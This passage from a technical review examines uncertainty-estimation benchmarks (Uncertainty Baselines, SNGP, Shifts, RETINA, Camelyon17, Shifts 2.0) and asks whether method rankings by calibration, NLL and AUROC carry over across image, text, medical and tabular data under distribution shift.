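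Each baseline has its own training script, which a researcher can copy and change without understanding the rest of the library. The baselines share their data preparation. Every CIFAR method, for example, receives images padded by four pixels, cropped at random and mirrored half the time. The standard metrics include accuracy, ECE, NLL and running time, and Nado and colleagues average the results over ten runs.

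The methods were tuned less uniformly. For the retinal task, Nado and colleagues describe one procedure in full. They tried 50 combinations of settings over a wide range, then another 50 in a narrower range around the best ones. They kept the combination with the highest AUROC on validation data and retrained the network on the training and validation images together. For CIFAR, ImageNet and the two text tasks, they refer the reader to the paper on each method. Nado and Tran describe all the baselines as extensively tuned, but the effort may still have differed between methods, since people who invent a method have a reason to tune it with special care.

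Researchers can use a checkpoint, the saved weights of a trained network, to apply a new metric without retraining. As of October 2021, Nado and Tran had fully released checkpoints and tuning results only for the retinal task. Exact reproduction also depends on the hardware. Nado and colleagues warn users that changing the number of processor cores "matters a lot", because it often determines how many examples the network sees at each training step.

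The library has a separate results table, or leaderboard, for each training dataset. In their paper, Nado and colleagues plotted the accuracy and calibration of eight methods on ImageNet and three variants of it, but left out the legend so that nobody would use the plot to pick a best method. They wanted to provide a starting point for new research. They did not try to find out whether methods rank in the same order on different leaderboards.

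### Few methods reached every kind of data

A full answer would need every method on every dataset. The list in the 2021 paper has 14 methods and seven datasets, which makes 98 possible combinations, and only 36 of them are filled. Here is the coverage of four of the datasets:

| Method | CIFAR | CLINC | Diabetic retinopathy | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | yes | yes | yes | no |
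| Deep ensemble | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SNGP | yes | yes | no | no |
| Variational inference | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Radial Bayesian neural network | no | no | yes | no |
| Seven others, mostly variants of ensembling | yes | no | no | no |

The library as published has eleven methods for CIFAR and three for CLINC. Only Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles appear in all of the image, text and medical tasks. With the deterministic baseline, that leaves three methods to rank, and two random rankings of three methods agree perfectly one time in six. The library could therefore show whether dropout and ensembles still beat the baseline on a new kind of data, but it could provide very little evidence about whether a longer ranking holds.

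The gaps narrowed but didn't close. If each of the 83 baselines in Nado and Tran's count is a different pairing of method and dataset, they cover about half of the 171 possible pairings of 19 methods with nine datasets. Band and colleagues later added a larger retinal benchmark after trying more than 400 configurations, and Plex, a 2022 study of large pretrained models, also built on the code. Nado and colleagues' library has never had a stable release. Its repository was still receiving changes in February 2026, but these may have been repairs rather than new baselines.

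### SNGP on photographs, text and DNA

SNGP is a good test of transfer because its inventors used this library to compare it with the same three methods on several kinds of data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SNGP and tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CLINC. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) added ImageNet and bacterial DNA.

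Liu and colleagues start from a flaw in ordinary neural classifiers, whose confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes. An input unlike anything in the training data can lie far from that boundary, and the network then classifies it with great confidence. They wanted confidence to depend instead on the input's distance from the training data, a property they call distance awareness.

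They justify this with a worst-case argument. Suppose that nothing is known about the labels of unfamiliar inputs. If there are two classes and the forecast for one of them is $p$, the Brier score will be $(1-p)^2$ or $p^2$, depending on which class turns out to be right. The larger of the two is smallest at $p=0.5$. With $K$ classes the safest forecast is $1/K$ for each, so the best overall prediction is a mixture:

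$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,\text{familiar})\,P(\text{familiar})+\tfrac1K\,P(\text{unfamiliar})$$

To use this formula, a model has to estimate how familiar an input is. Liu and colleagues concede that equal probabilities are too cautious when an unfamiliar class resembles a familiar one. A network trained on trucks, but not on pickup trucks, should probably still give "truck" a higher probability than other classes when it is shown a pickup.

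SNGP approximates the mixture in two steps. The first protects distances inside the network. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. Spectral normalization limits the layer's weights so that, when two inputs are a certain distance apart, their corrections differ by at most $\alpha$ times that distance. If $\alpha$ is below 1, then after $m$ layers the internal features $h(x)$ satisfy

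$$(1-\alpha)^m\,d(x,x')\;\le\;\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\;\le\;(1+\alpha)^m\,d(x,x')$$

where $d$ is the distance between the inputs. The guarantee is looser than it looks. With $\alpha=0.5$ and twelve layers, the network may still shrink a distance by a factor of 4,096 or stretch it by a factor of 130. In practice Liu and colleagues treat the limit on the weights as one more setting to tune. For two sentences, $d$ has to reflect how much their meanings differ, not how many words.

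In the second step, the last-layer Gaussian process turns distance from the training data into a variance $v(x)$ for each input. The prediction is then

$$p(y\mid x)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z(x)}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}\right)$$

with $z(x)$ for the logits. The denominator works like a temperature chosen separately for every input. If two classes have logits that differ by 4, an input with no variance gets a confidence of 0.98, and an input with a variance of 20 gets 0.79. Ordinary temperature scaling would lower both by the same rule.

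The 2022 results cover five datasets. Lower is better for both scores, and the numbers in brackets are ranks.

| Score | Data | Deterministic baseline | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | CIFAR-10 | 0.183 (4) | 0.145 (2) | 0.124 (1) | 0.149 (3) |
| NLL | CIFAR-100 | 0.941 (4) | 0.762 (3) | 0.674 (1) | 0.761 (2) |
| NLL | ImageNet | 0.939 (4) | 0.919 (2) | 0.857 (1) | 0.930 (3) |
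| NLL | CLINC | 3.559 (4) | 1.658 (3) | 1.062 (1) | 1.218 (2) |
| NLL | Bacterial DNA | 0.487 (4) | 0.480 (3) | 0.373 (1) | 0.417 (2) |
| ECE | CIFAR-10 | 0.028 (4) | 0.013 (2) | 0.011 (1) | 0.017 (3) |
| ECE | CIFAR-100 | 0.107 (4) | 0.031 (2) | 0.041 (3) | 0.030 (1) |
| ECE | ImageNet | 0.032 (4) | 0.026 (3) | 0.017 (2) | 0.013 (1) |
| ECE | CLINC | 0.024 (4) | 0.021 (3) | 0.013 (1) | 0.014 (2) |
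| ECE | Bacterial DNA | 0.049 (4) | 0.033 (3) | 0.014 (1) | 0.019 (2) |

SNGP, dropout and the ensemble each beat the baseline on all five datasets and by both scores, so in that sense the gains transferred completely. The order by NLL also hardly changes, with the ensemble always first and the baseline always last. Dropout and SNGP trade second and third place, once by a difference of only 0.001. But the size of the gain varies by dataset. SNGP lowers NLL by 19% on both CIFAR datasets, by 14% on DNA and by about 1% on ImageNet.

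On CLINC it lowers NLL by 66%, but Liu and colleagues measured calibration there on in-scope and out-of-scope requests together, and the NLL appears to include both too. The baseline's average NLL is 3.559, although it gets 96.5% of the in-scope requests right. If its mistakes on those requests alone produced that average, each would need an NLL of about 100, which would require an implausibly small probability for the correct answer. The CLINC figure is therefore probably closer to a measure of OOD detection than the NLL on photographs is.

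Rankings by ECE are less stable, and the type of data doesn't explain the differences. The rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain the same kind of small photograph, have a Spearman correlation of only 0.2, while those on CIFAR-10 and CLINC, a text dataset, have a correlation of 0.8.

Much of this is probably noise. In 2020, Liu and colleagues tested the same four methods on CIFAR-100 with the same type of network, also averaging ten runs. Their ECE was 0.021 for the ensemble, 0.025 for SNGP, 0.050 for dropout and 0.085 for the baseline. By 2022 the ensemble had fallen from first to third. The two rankings correlate at only 0.4, although the dataset, the network and most of the research group were the same. The ensemble's change is several times its error bar, so some detail of the set-up had probably changed. A correlation of 0.4 between a photograph task and a text task is therefore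 weak evidence that the type of data made the difference.

### When SNGP beats an ensemble

Liu and colleagues expected SNGP to be strongest at recognizing foreign inputs. In the 2022 tests it separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.947 for the ensemble. Its lead was larger for networks trained on CIFAR-100, at 0.846 to 0.812. But the ensemble did better when the foreign images were also small photographs of objects, scoring 0.914 to SNGP's 0.902 when CIFAR-10 was the training data and CIFAR-100 the foreign data, and 0.814 to 0.798 when the two were swapped. This fits the theory fairly well, because distance from the training data should help most when foreign inputs look different. The two methods were practically level on CLINC and DNA, at 0.969 to 0.964 and 0.672 to 0.671.

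In the 2020 paper, SNGP beat the ensemble on all four photograph pairings. Liu and colleagues measured detection by the area under a precision-recall curve, which depends on how common the foreign inputs are. They computed uncertainty from the size of the logits, which they had found worked better for distance-aware models. The main results in 2022 instead used AUROC and softmax confidence. Both papers' choices are defensible, but the claim that SNGP detects foreign photographs better than an ensemble depends on which are used.

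The part of SNGP that produced the gain also differed between tasks. Liu and colleagues tested each of its two components alone, and these are the 2022 calibration errors:

| Data | Baseline | Spectral normalization only | Gaussian process only | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.107 | 0.111 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| CLINC | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.075 | 0.014 |
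| Bacterial DNA | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.019 |

Nearly all of SNGP's gain on the small photographs came from the Gaussian process, while most of its gain on DNA came from spectral normalization. On CLINC, each component alone made calibration worse than the baseline, and only the combination helped. The gain carried over from images to text and DNA, but probably for different reasons, which makes it harder to predict how SNGP would perform on a fourth kind of data.

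Combining SNGP with ensembling also gave mixed results. An ensemble of SNGP networks had a lower NLL than an ordinary ensemble on all five datasets, and it was better calibrated on both CIFAR datasets and CLINC. But the calibration gain did not carry over to ImageNet, where its ECE was 0.039 compared with the ordinary ensemble's 0.017, or to DNA, where it was 0.049 compared with 0.014.

SNGP's advantage in speed was more consistent. In the 2020 tests, it took 1.6 times as long as the baseline to process a CIFAR-10 image and 1.7 times as long to process a CLINC request. The ensemble of ten networks took about ten times as long on CIFAR-10 and eight times as long on CLINC. For a system that has to answer quickly, the more important result may be that SNGP came a close second to the ensemble on CLINC in a fifth of the running time.

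Other single-network methods fared worse, but omissions from the published comparison partly obscure this. IsoMax+, which classifies an input by its distance from a prototype of each class, was the best of six single-network variants at distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images after training on CIFAR-10. When trained on CIFAR-100 instead, it was the worst at distinguishing the two, below even the baseline. Liu and colleagues left it and a similar method out of the ImageNet results because such methods tended to lose accuracy there, and out of the CLINC results because nobody had validated versions for data other than images. Ovadia and colleagues' results were similarly incomplete for variational inference.

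All these numbers come from SNGP's inventors, who also ran the rival methods. *SNGP BERT Pytorch*, a reimplementation in a different programming framework, provides some outside confirmation of the text result. It reached an AUROC of 0.974 on CLINC, slightly above the original 0.969, with slightly lower accuracy. SNGP's own score is therefore probably real, but the reimplementation doesn't test how well Liu and colleagues had tuned the ensemble and dropout.

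### Shifts and its retention curves

Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, thought that the field's datasets were a bigger problem than its code. Most work on uncertainty used small tables or image classification, and even WILDS, a new collection of datasets with real-world shifts, consisted mostly of images. Their group included researchers from the technology company Yandex, whose services supplied much of the data. The collection has three tasks:

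- predicting temperature and precipitation from a table of weather measurements and forecasts;
- translating text, including informal posts from the website Reddit;
- predicting how vehicles will move, from self-driving car data.

Only precipitation forecasting is an ordinary classification task. Translations are sequences of words and vehicle paths are sequences of positions, so accuracy and ECE don't apply to them directly.

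Malinin and colleagues obtained a natural shift in their weather data by splitting the records by time and climate. The data have ten million rows, each with 123 weather features, and span September 2018 to September 2019. The models train on records up to April 8 from tropical, dry and mild temperate climates. The shifted test records come from snowy and polar climates between mid-May and early July. Both climate and season therefore differ from training, as they might when a forecasting service expands into a new region. This shift is harder to analyse than an image blur of known strength, because several things change together.

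Malinin and colleagues also objected to the usual practice of measuring robustness, meaning how little the error grows under shift, separately from uncertainty. Researchers often judged uncertainty estimates by whether they could be used to distinguish shifted inputs from familiar ones. But a model may be accurate on some shifted inputs, in which case its uncertainty should be low, and it may fail on rare inputs that count as familiar. Malinin and colleagues therefore test whether uncertainty predicts error on both shifted and familiar inputs.

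They measure this with an error-retention curve. Take five invented temperature forecasts, sorted from the most uncertain to the least, which miss by 4, 1, 2, 1 and 1 degrees. The squared errors are 16, 1, 4, 1 and 1. With all five forecasts retained, the mean squared error is $23/5=4.6$. Now an expert replaces the most uncertain forecast with the true temperature, so its error becomes zero, and the mean over all five cases falls to $7/5=1.4$. The expert continues down the list:

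| Forecasts retained | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

Joining these points with straight lines gives the curve. The area under it, called R-AUC, is 1.10, and a lower area is better. If the uncertainties had ranked the errors perfectly, with the 2-degree miss second, the area would be 0.98. If they carried no information, the curve would on average be a straight line from 4.6 to 0, with an area of 2.3.

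Geifman and El-Yaniv's selective risk averages only over the cases that the model still answers, so at 80% retention it would be $7/4=1.75$ instead of 1.4. The retention curve also counts the expert's answers, so it describes the combined error of the model and the expert.

Malinin and colleagues add a second curve for users who only need to know whether a forecast is good enough. They set a limit on the acceptable error, treat the most certain forecasts as acceptable, and compute the F1 score. The score is high when most of the chosen forecasts are within the limit and few forecasts within the limit are left out. If the limit in the example is 1 degree, three forecasts in the whole set are acceptable. A user who keeps the three most certain forecasts gets two of them, so the F1 score is 2/3.

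A single score for error and uncertainty is useful for choosing a complete system, but less useful for finding out whether a gain in uncertainty carries over to other tasks. Suppose a second model misses every temperature by 1 degree and gives all five forecasts the same uncertainty. Its mean squared error is 1.0 and its R-AUC is 0.5, less than half of the first model's 1.10, although its uncertainty is useless. A method could lower R-AUC on weather by ranking doubtful cases better and on translation by making fewer mistakes. Dividing R-AUC by the error at full retention helps to separate these two effects. The result is 0.24 for the first model and 0.50 for the second, and random ordering would also give 0.50.

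For the weather task, Malinin and colleagues trained ensembles of ten models with CatBoost, a program that builds its predictions from many small decision trees. The ensemble reduced the typical temperature error (RMSE) from 1.60 to 1.52 degrees (5%) on familiar test data and from 2.60 to 2.37 degrees (9%) on shifted data. In the precipitation task, it raised accuracy under shift from 44.5% to 46.7%, compared with 30.0% for always predicting the most common class. Averaging several models therefore helps beyond neural networks, and for temperature it helped more under shift. These figures measure the quality of the predictions, though, and more accurate forecasts don't guarantee better estimates of their error.

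Malinin and colleagues chose ensembles as their baselines for all three tasks because ensembles need little adaptation and no advance information about the shift. That was a sensible choice for a first set of results on such different problems. They left comparisons with dropout and SNGP to later work, so the original Shifts results can show whether ensembling helps on tables, translations and traffic, but not whether it would still beat those methods there.

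## Medical images: retinal screening and tissue slides

The first version of Uncertainty Baselines had only one retinal test set, and Shifts compared few methods. Band and colleagues used the Uncertainty Baselines code to build RETINA, a larger medical benchmark that tests twelve methods under two kinds of shift. Within each task, RETINA tests the same trained networks on familiar and shifted photographs, so differences in training can't explain a change in the methods' ranking. The question about each eye also stays the same. If the ranking still changes, there is little reason to expect a ranking from small photographs of animals and vehicles to hold in a clinic.

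### Two shifts in retinal screening

The training photographs come from EyePACS, a US collection in which an expert graded each eye from 0 (no diabetic retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced form). The model has to separate grades 2 and above, which count as sight-threatening, from grades 0 and 1. Every method uses a ResNet-50, which has about ten times as many parameters as the networks in the earlier retinal study by Filos and colleagues.

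Six of the methods use a single model: the deterministic baseline, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and three related variational methods. Radial variational inference samples the direction and length of the random change to the weights separately. Function-space variational inference places its prior on the network's outputs instead of its weights, and here only the last layer is random. The rank-1 method uses one fixed matrix of weights per layer and learns random factors that rescale its rows and columns. Each of the other six methods is an ensemble of three networks of one of these kinds.

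Band and colleagues tried at least 32 combinations of settings for each single-model method and task, and more than 400 in all. They kept the settings with the highest AUROC on US validation images and retrained each chosen network from six random seeds.

In the first task, Severity Shift, the networks train on 33,545 photographs of grades 0 to 2. The shifted test set has 3,524 photographs of grades 3 and 4. Severe disease mostly looks like a stronger version of moderate disease, so a good model should still detect it but be less certain. Every eye in the shifted set is diseased, so accuracy there is the share that the model detects.

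Dropout detected 86.4% of severe cases without referral. After it referred half of the cases, it detected 99.5% of the severe cases that remained. The baseline detected 74.4% and 93.2%, respectively. Radial variational inference did much worse, at 52.0% and 59.3%, although the second figure has a standard error of 14 points.

On severe cases, the methods ranked in roughly the same order as on familiar photographs. Band and colleagues don't report rank correlations, so the ones here are calculated from their published averages. The Spearman correlation between the six single models' accuracy on familiar cases and on severe cases is 0.54 without referral and 0.90 when the models refer 70% of cases. Dropout ranked first on both sets at both referral rates.

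### The reversal on Indian photographs

Country Shift has a different result. The networks train on 35,126 US photographs of all grades and are then tested on 2,929 from APTOS, a collection from India with different patients, different cameras and noisier images. Here are the scores of the six single models in percent, with standard errors:

| Method | AUROC, no referral: US | AUROC, no referral: India | AUROC, 70% referred: US | AUROC, 70% referred: India | Accuracy, 70% referred: US | Accuracy, 70% referred: India |
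|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4 ± 0.2 | 94.0 ± 0.2 | 97.4 ± 0.1 | 65.3 ± 1.7 | 98.1 ± 0.0 | 88.2 ± 0.4 |
| Function-space | 88.5 ± 0.1 | 94.1 ± 0.1 | 94.3 ± 0.3 | 77.2 ± 4.6 | 97.2 ± 0.1 | 89.8 ± 0.3 |
| Deterministic baseline | 87.4 ± 1.3 | 92.2 ± 0.2 | 94.9 ± 1.1 | 55.4 ± 4.3 | 96.5 ± 0.3 | 85.4 ± 1.2 |
| Rank-1 | 85.6 ± 1.4 | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 75.1 ± 7.8 | 96.4 ± 0.4 | 89.5 ± 1.5 |
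| Mean-field | 83.3 ± 0.2 | 91.4 ± 0.2 | 88.2 ± 0.7 | 93.0 ± 0.6 | 95.9 ± 0.1 | 92.7 ± 0.5 |
| Radial | 83.2 ± 0.5 | 90.7 ± 0.7 | 91.2 ± 1.3 | 66.4 ± 2.1 | 83.8 ± 5.5 | 85.9 ± 1.0 |

Dropout is the best single model on the US photographs by every measure in the table. On the Indian photographs, its AUROC after referring 70% of cases is 65.3, compared with 93.0 for mean-field variational inference. At the same referral rate on the US photographs, mean-field variational inference has the lowest AUROC of the six models.

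These are the rank correlations between the US and Indian photographs, again calculated from the published averages:

| Share referred | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 50% | −0.60 | 0.03 |
| 70% | −0.77 | −0.03 |

The ranking of the methods carries over almost perfectly without referral. With referral, the ranking by accuracy does not carry over at all, and the ranking by AUROC roughly reverses.

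With only six methods, about one in twenty pairs of random rankings would have a correlation of −0.77 or lower. Several methods next to each other in the Indian ranking are also within each other's error bars. Swapping the two closest pairs, function-space with rank-1 and radial with dropout, changes the correlation only to −0.71. Adding the six ensembles gives −0.64 for all twelve methods, but the ensembles consist of the same networks, so they aren't independent evidence. The exact figure therefore means little, but the US ranking would clearly have been a bad guide to referral in India. The 28-point gap between mean-field variational inference and dropout is many times its standard error.

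### What referral leaves behind

Referral changes which photographs count towards the score. At a referral rate of 70%, about 880 of the 2,929 Indian photographs remain. The model is most certain about these and gives nearly all of them a disease probability close to 0 or 1, so the AUROC now depends mainly on confident mistakes.

A rough calculation shows how. Let $a$ be the share of the remaining diseased eyes that the model confidently calls healthy, and $b$ the share of the remaining healthy eyes that it confidently calls diseased. If all probabilities near 0 count as tied, and likewise all those near 1, then

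$$\text{AUROC}\approx(1-a)(1-b)+\tfrac12\bigl[a(1-b)+(1-a)b\bigr]=1-\frac{a+b}{2}$$

Dropout's AUROC of 0.653 corresponds to $a+b\approx0.69$, yet it classifies 88.2% of the remaining images correctly. Both figures can hold only if one class has shrunk to at most about 17% of those images and the model misclassifies most of it. If that class is the diseased one, a clinic that sends 70% of its patients to an expert would still miss most of the disease among the other 30%.

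Band and colleagues conclude that most methods fail on Country Shift, and that referring cases by their uncertainty is no better than referring them at random. By AUROC it is much worse than random, which would leave dropout's score at about 94, while referral by uncertainty lowers it to 65. The results are less bad by accuracy, which random referral would also leave unchanged on average. All the single models except the baseline are more accurate after referring 70% of cases. Dropout gains little in India, from 86.8% to 88.2%, compared with 90.9% to 98.1% in the US. Mean-field variational inference gains 8.6 points in India, not far below its 10.2 in the US.

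AUROC after referral can fall even when the uncertainty estimates correctly flag likely errors, because referral may leave very few diseased eyes. In the Severity Shift task, referring half of the familiar photographs lowered the deep ensemble's AUROC from 85.1 to 82.0 but raised its accuracy from 89.3% to 96.3%. The correlation of −0.77 therefore probably overstates the reversal. The accuracy figures, which show a correlation near zero, are a more reliable summary.

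### Why the usual score gave no warning

Without referral, every method had a higher AUROC in India than in the US. British health service guidance recommends that a screening system catch at least 85% of diseased eyes and clear at least 80% of healthy ones. Only dropout and its ensemble met this standard on the US photographs, while essentially all the methods met it on the Indian ones. A hospital that looked only at AUROC would have concluded that the methods transferred well to Indian patients.

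AUROC averages over every pair of one diseased and one healthy eye, so a few hundred badly misjudged eyes have little effect on it. It also doesn't show whether the model made a mistake with 55% or 99% confidence, and that confidence determines whether the patient sees an expert.

Band and colleagues checked whether a different mix of mild and severe cases could explain the result. They resampled the Indian photographs to match the US proportions of the five grades. AUROC without referral rose further, while the results after heavy referral improved only slightly and the order of the methods hardly changed. The cause is therefore probably a difference in cameras or patients, though the data can't separate their effects.

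Using uncertainty to detect the shift itself would also have failed. Band and colleagues measured how well uncertainty separates Indian from US photographs. Ten of the twelve methods had an AUROC below 50, meaning they generally assigned lower uncertainty to the unfamiliar Indian photographs. Only mean-field variational inference and its ensemble were above chance, at 51.2 and 52.4.

This kind of detection score was a useful guide to accuracy on one retinal shift and a misleading one on the other. On Country Shift, the single models that detected the shift better also tended to be more accurate after referral, with a rank correlation of 0.84. On Severity Shift, they tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. Dropout had the worst detection score there because it assigned less uncertainty to severe cases than to ordinary ones, yet its predictions for severe cases were usually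 right. Radial variational inference detected the shift best but missed about half of the severe cases. Malinin and colleagues had objected to detection scores on these grounds when they designed Shifts.

### How much depends on the set-up

The Country Shift results favor mean-field variational inference, but other results in the same benchmark weaken the case for using it in hospitals. All the scores so far come from networks tuned only on US images. Band and colleagues repeated the tuning with 733 Indian photographs among the validation images. They used these photographs only to select the settings, not to train the networks.

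Each score here is a method's AUROC on the Indian photographs, averaged over all referral rates. With the new settings, radial variational inference rose from 77.7 ± 1.3 to 91.7 ± 1.8 and became the best single model. Mean-field variational inference fell from 88.7 ± 0.8 to 84.3 ± 2.5, which moved it from first to fourth. The old and new rankings of the six methods on these photographs have a correlation of 0.14.

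Image preparation mattered about as much. Before training, the software subtracts the local average colour from each photograph, and one setting controls the size of the area it averages over. Changing this setting from 30 to 20 raised the deep ensemble's AUROC on Indian photographs from 67.4 to 82.2 at a referral rate of 70%. That would move the ensemble from seventh to fourth of the twelve methods if the other methods' scores stayed the same.

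At a referral rate of 70%, all six kinds of ensemble had a higher AUROC than the corresponding single models on the US photographs, but on the Indian photographs three were better and three were worse. The rank-1 ensemble gained 17 points there, while the radial ensemble lost more than five.

The result for mean-field variational inference also contradicts earlier evidence from the same two sources of photographs. In Filos and colleagues' study, dropout did better than mean-field variational inference on Indian images when the models referred half of them. In RETINA, variational inference leads 93.8 to 87.4 at the same referral rate. The two studies used different networks and different implementations. Band and colleagues used several techniques to stabilise training, such as letting the centre of the prior follow the learned weights so that the method penalises only their spread. As on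 the UCI tables, the ranking of variational inference depends a good deal on how it is implemented.

### Tissue slides from five hospitals

Results from retinal images might not hold for other medical images, so it is useful to look at a second kind. Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift*, tested eight methods on Camelyon17, a collection of 50 annotated slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals, which used three makes of scanner. The researchers cut each slide into small square tiles and used a ResNet-34 to predict whether each tile contains tumour.

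They set up two covariate shifts. In the weak one, the networks train on hospitals that together use all three scanners, and the two unseen hospitals use one of these. In the strong one, the three training hospitals use the same make of scanner, and the two unseen hospitals use the other makes.

The methods include test-time augmentation, which runs one network on several altered copies of the same tile, such as rotated or recoloured ones, and averages the predictions. Mehrtens and colleagues score each method by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of tiles rejected as too uncertain. They use balanced accuracy, which gives tumour and healthy tissue equal weight. Higher scores are better, and ranks are in brackets.

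| Method | Weak shift: training hospitals | Weak shift: unseen hospitals | Strong shift: training hospitals | Strong shift: unseen hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic baseline | 0.911 (7) | 0.938 (5) | 0.906 (4) | 0.940 (8) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.917 (3) | 0.935 (6) | 0.918 (3) | 0.964 (3) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.912 (6) | 0.947 (2) | 0.886 (8) | 0.961 (5) |
| Ensemble with dropout | 0.913 (5) | 0.949 (1) | 0.905 (5) | 0.963 (4) |
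| Test-time augmentation | 0.920 (1) | 0.931 (7) | 0.932 (2) | 0.961 (6) |
| Ensemble with augmentation | 0.905 (8) | 0.928 (8) | 0.933 (1) | 0.955 (7) |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.916 (4) | 0.947 (3) | 0.895 (7) | 0.964 (2) |
| Ensemble with variational inference | 0.918 (2) | 0.946 (4) | 0.896 (6) | 0.974 (1) |

The rank correlation between training and unseen hospitals, calculated from these results, is −0.02 for the weak shift and −0.52 for the strong one. About one in ten pairs of random rankings would have a correlation at least as negative as −0.52. Under the strong shift, the ensemble with augmentation beats the ensemble with variational inference by 0.037 on the training hospitals but loses to it by 0.019 on the unseen ones. This part of the reversal is well outside the noise, as the standard deviations over five runs are between 0.002 and 0.010. Variational inference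 again did better on unseen hospitals than expected from its results on the training hospitals.

But the shift can't be the whole explanation, because the two columns for training hospitals involve no shift and still have a correlation of −0.05. The order changed completely when a different set of hospitals supplied the training and test slides. In the weak-shift set-up, the scores on the training hospitals differ by at most 0.015, while the standard deviations range from 0.005 to 0.033, so that ranking is mostly noise.

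Another problem is that the test set has only six slides from the training hospitals, two from each. These yield many tiles, but tiles from one slide share the same patient, stain and scanner. Mehrtens and colleagues found that the choice of slides strongly affected scores and rankings. The methods even did better on the unseen hospitals than on the familiar ones, because two of the unseen hospitals had slides with unusually large tumours, and tiles full of tumour are the easiest to classify.

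The methods ranked differently again on calibration. Mehrtens and colleagues computed the ECE of each slide and took the median, which reduces the influence of unusual slides. In the strong-shift test, the deterministic baseline was the worst calibrated of the eight methods on the training hospitals, with an ECE of 0.018, but the best on the unseen hospitals, with 0.038. The ensemble with variational inference was best at rejecting doubtful tiles from the unseen hospitals, but it had the highest ECE there, 0.061. Similarly, on the Indian retinal photographs, mean-field variational inference had the best AUROC after referral but an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.09 for dropout.

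Mehrtens and colleagues recommend ensembles as the most consistent choice. They note that dropout and variational inference often did little better than the baseline, unlike on ordinary photographs. The accuracy-rejection scores support this advice only moderately. Combining networks improved on the single version in 11 of 16 comparisons, but it made three of the four methods slightly worse on the unseen hospitals of the weak shift. The better argument for the plain ensemble is that it lost to the baseline only once, by 0.002. Dropout, variational inference and augmentation also lost once each, but by larger margins of 0.019, 0.011 and 0.007.

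Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, Mehrtens and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some training tiles. Ensembles were usually still more accurate than single models, but they were no longer better calibrated. In the other, models predicted a genetic feature of bowel tumours from whole slides, with 60 test slides from hospitals not included in the training data. Rejecting uncertain slides raised accuracy. Ensembles again did better than single models, but dropout did not improve on the baseline.

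### A brain-scan task where the order held

The ranking of methods doesn't always change in a new hospital. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added a task in which a network marks multiple sclerosis lesions on brain MRI scans, one voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) at a time. The networks train on only 33 scans from four places in France and the Netherlands. The shifted test set has 74 scans from Lausanne, Switzerland, and a development set has 25 from Ljubljana, Slovenia.

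Malinin and colleagues compare three networks, each alone and in an ensemble of five. The first is a standard U-Net, a convolutional network that marks regions of an image. The second is the same network with dropout, and its "ensemble" is five random passes through one model. The third, UNETR, is partly a transformer. They score the marked lesions with a version of the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with experts' markings. Higher is better for Dice and lower is better for R-AUC, and both are in percent.

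| Model | Overlap: familiar | Overlap: Lausanne | R-AUC: familiar | R-AUC: Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 67.6 | 55.8 | 2.77 | 9.87 |
| U-Net with dropout | 63.9 | 54.4 | 2.66 | 9.71 |
| UNETR | 69.3 | 56.8 | 1.95 | 6.47 |
| U-Net ensemble | 68.9 | 57.5 | 1.76 | 7.40 |
| Dropout ensemble | 61.8 | 50.1 | 2.52 | 7.89 |
| UNETR ensemble | 71.4 | 59.5 | 0.63 | 2.88 |

All six models perform much worse on the Lausanne scans, but they rank in nearly the same order. The rank correlation of R-AUC is 0.94 between the familiar scans and the Lausanne scans, and exactly 1 between the two development sets, the second of which is from Ljubljana.

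This is weaker evidence for transfer than it looks, because a better network lowers R-AUC even if its uncertainty estimates are no better, and half of the comparison here is between networks. But the correlation is still 0.83 when R-AUC is divided by the error before any expert help, so the methods' ranking by quality of uncertainty seems to have held fairly well. The methods also differ far more here than on the tissue slides. The UNETR ensemble's R-AUC is less than half of any rival's in both places, and a lead that large is unlikely to disappear at a new hospital.

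The accuracy of the markings and the quality of the uncertainty need separate scores, because dropout can worsen one while improving the other. On the Ljubljana data, averaging several dropout passes made the markings worse, reducing overlap from 48.4 to 44.7, but made the uncertainty a better guide to the errors, improving R-AUC from 8.76 to 6.77 (lower is better).

Shifts 2.0 also has a task outside medicine, predicting a cargo ship's engine power from a table of speed, weather and sea conditions. The shifted records come from later dates and stronger winds. Of four single models, mean-field variational inference had the lowest error on both familiar and shifted records, followed by dropout, an ordinary network and a formula-based model from the company that supplied the data. Malinin and colleagues also simulated ships in uniformly random combinations of conditions, including rare ones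 such as high speed in severe weather. On the simulated data, the formula-based model moved from last to first, with a typical error of 1,213 kilowatts compared with 1,458 for variational inference. The ranking therefore stayed the same under one kind of shift but changed under the other, much as it did in the two retinal tasks.

### Disagreement about individual patients

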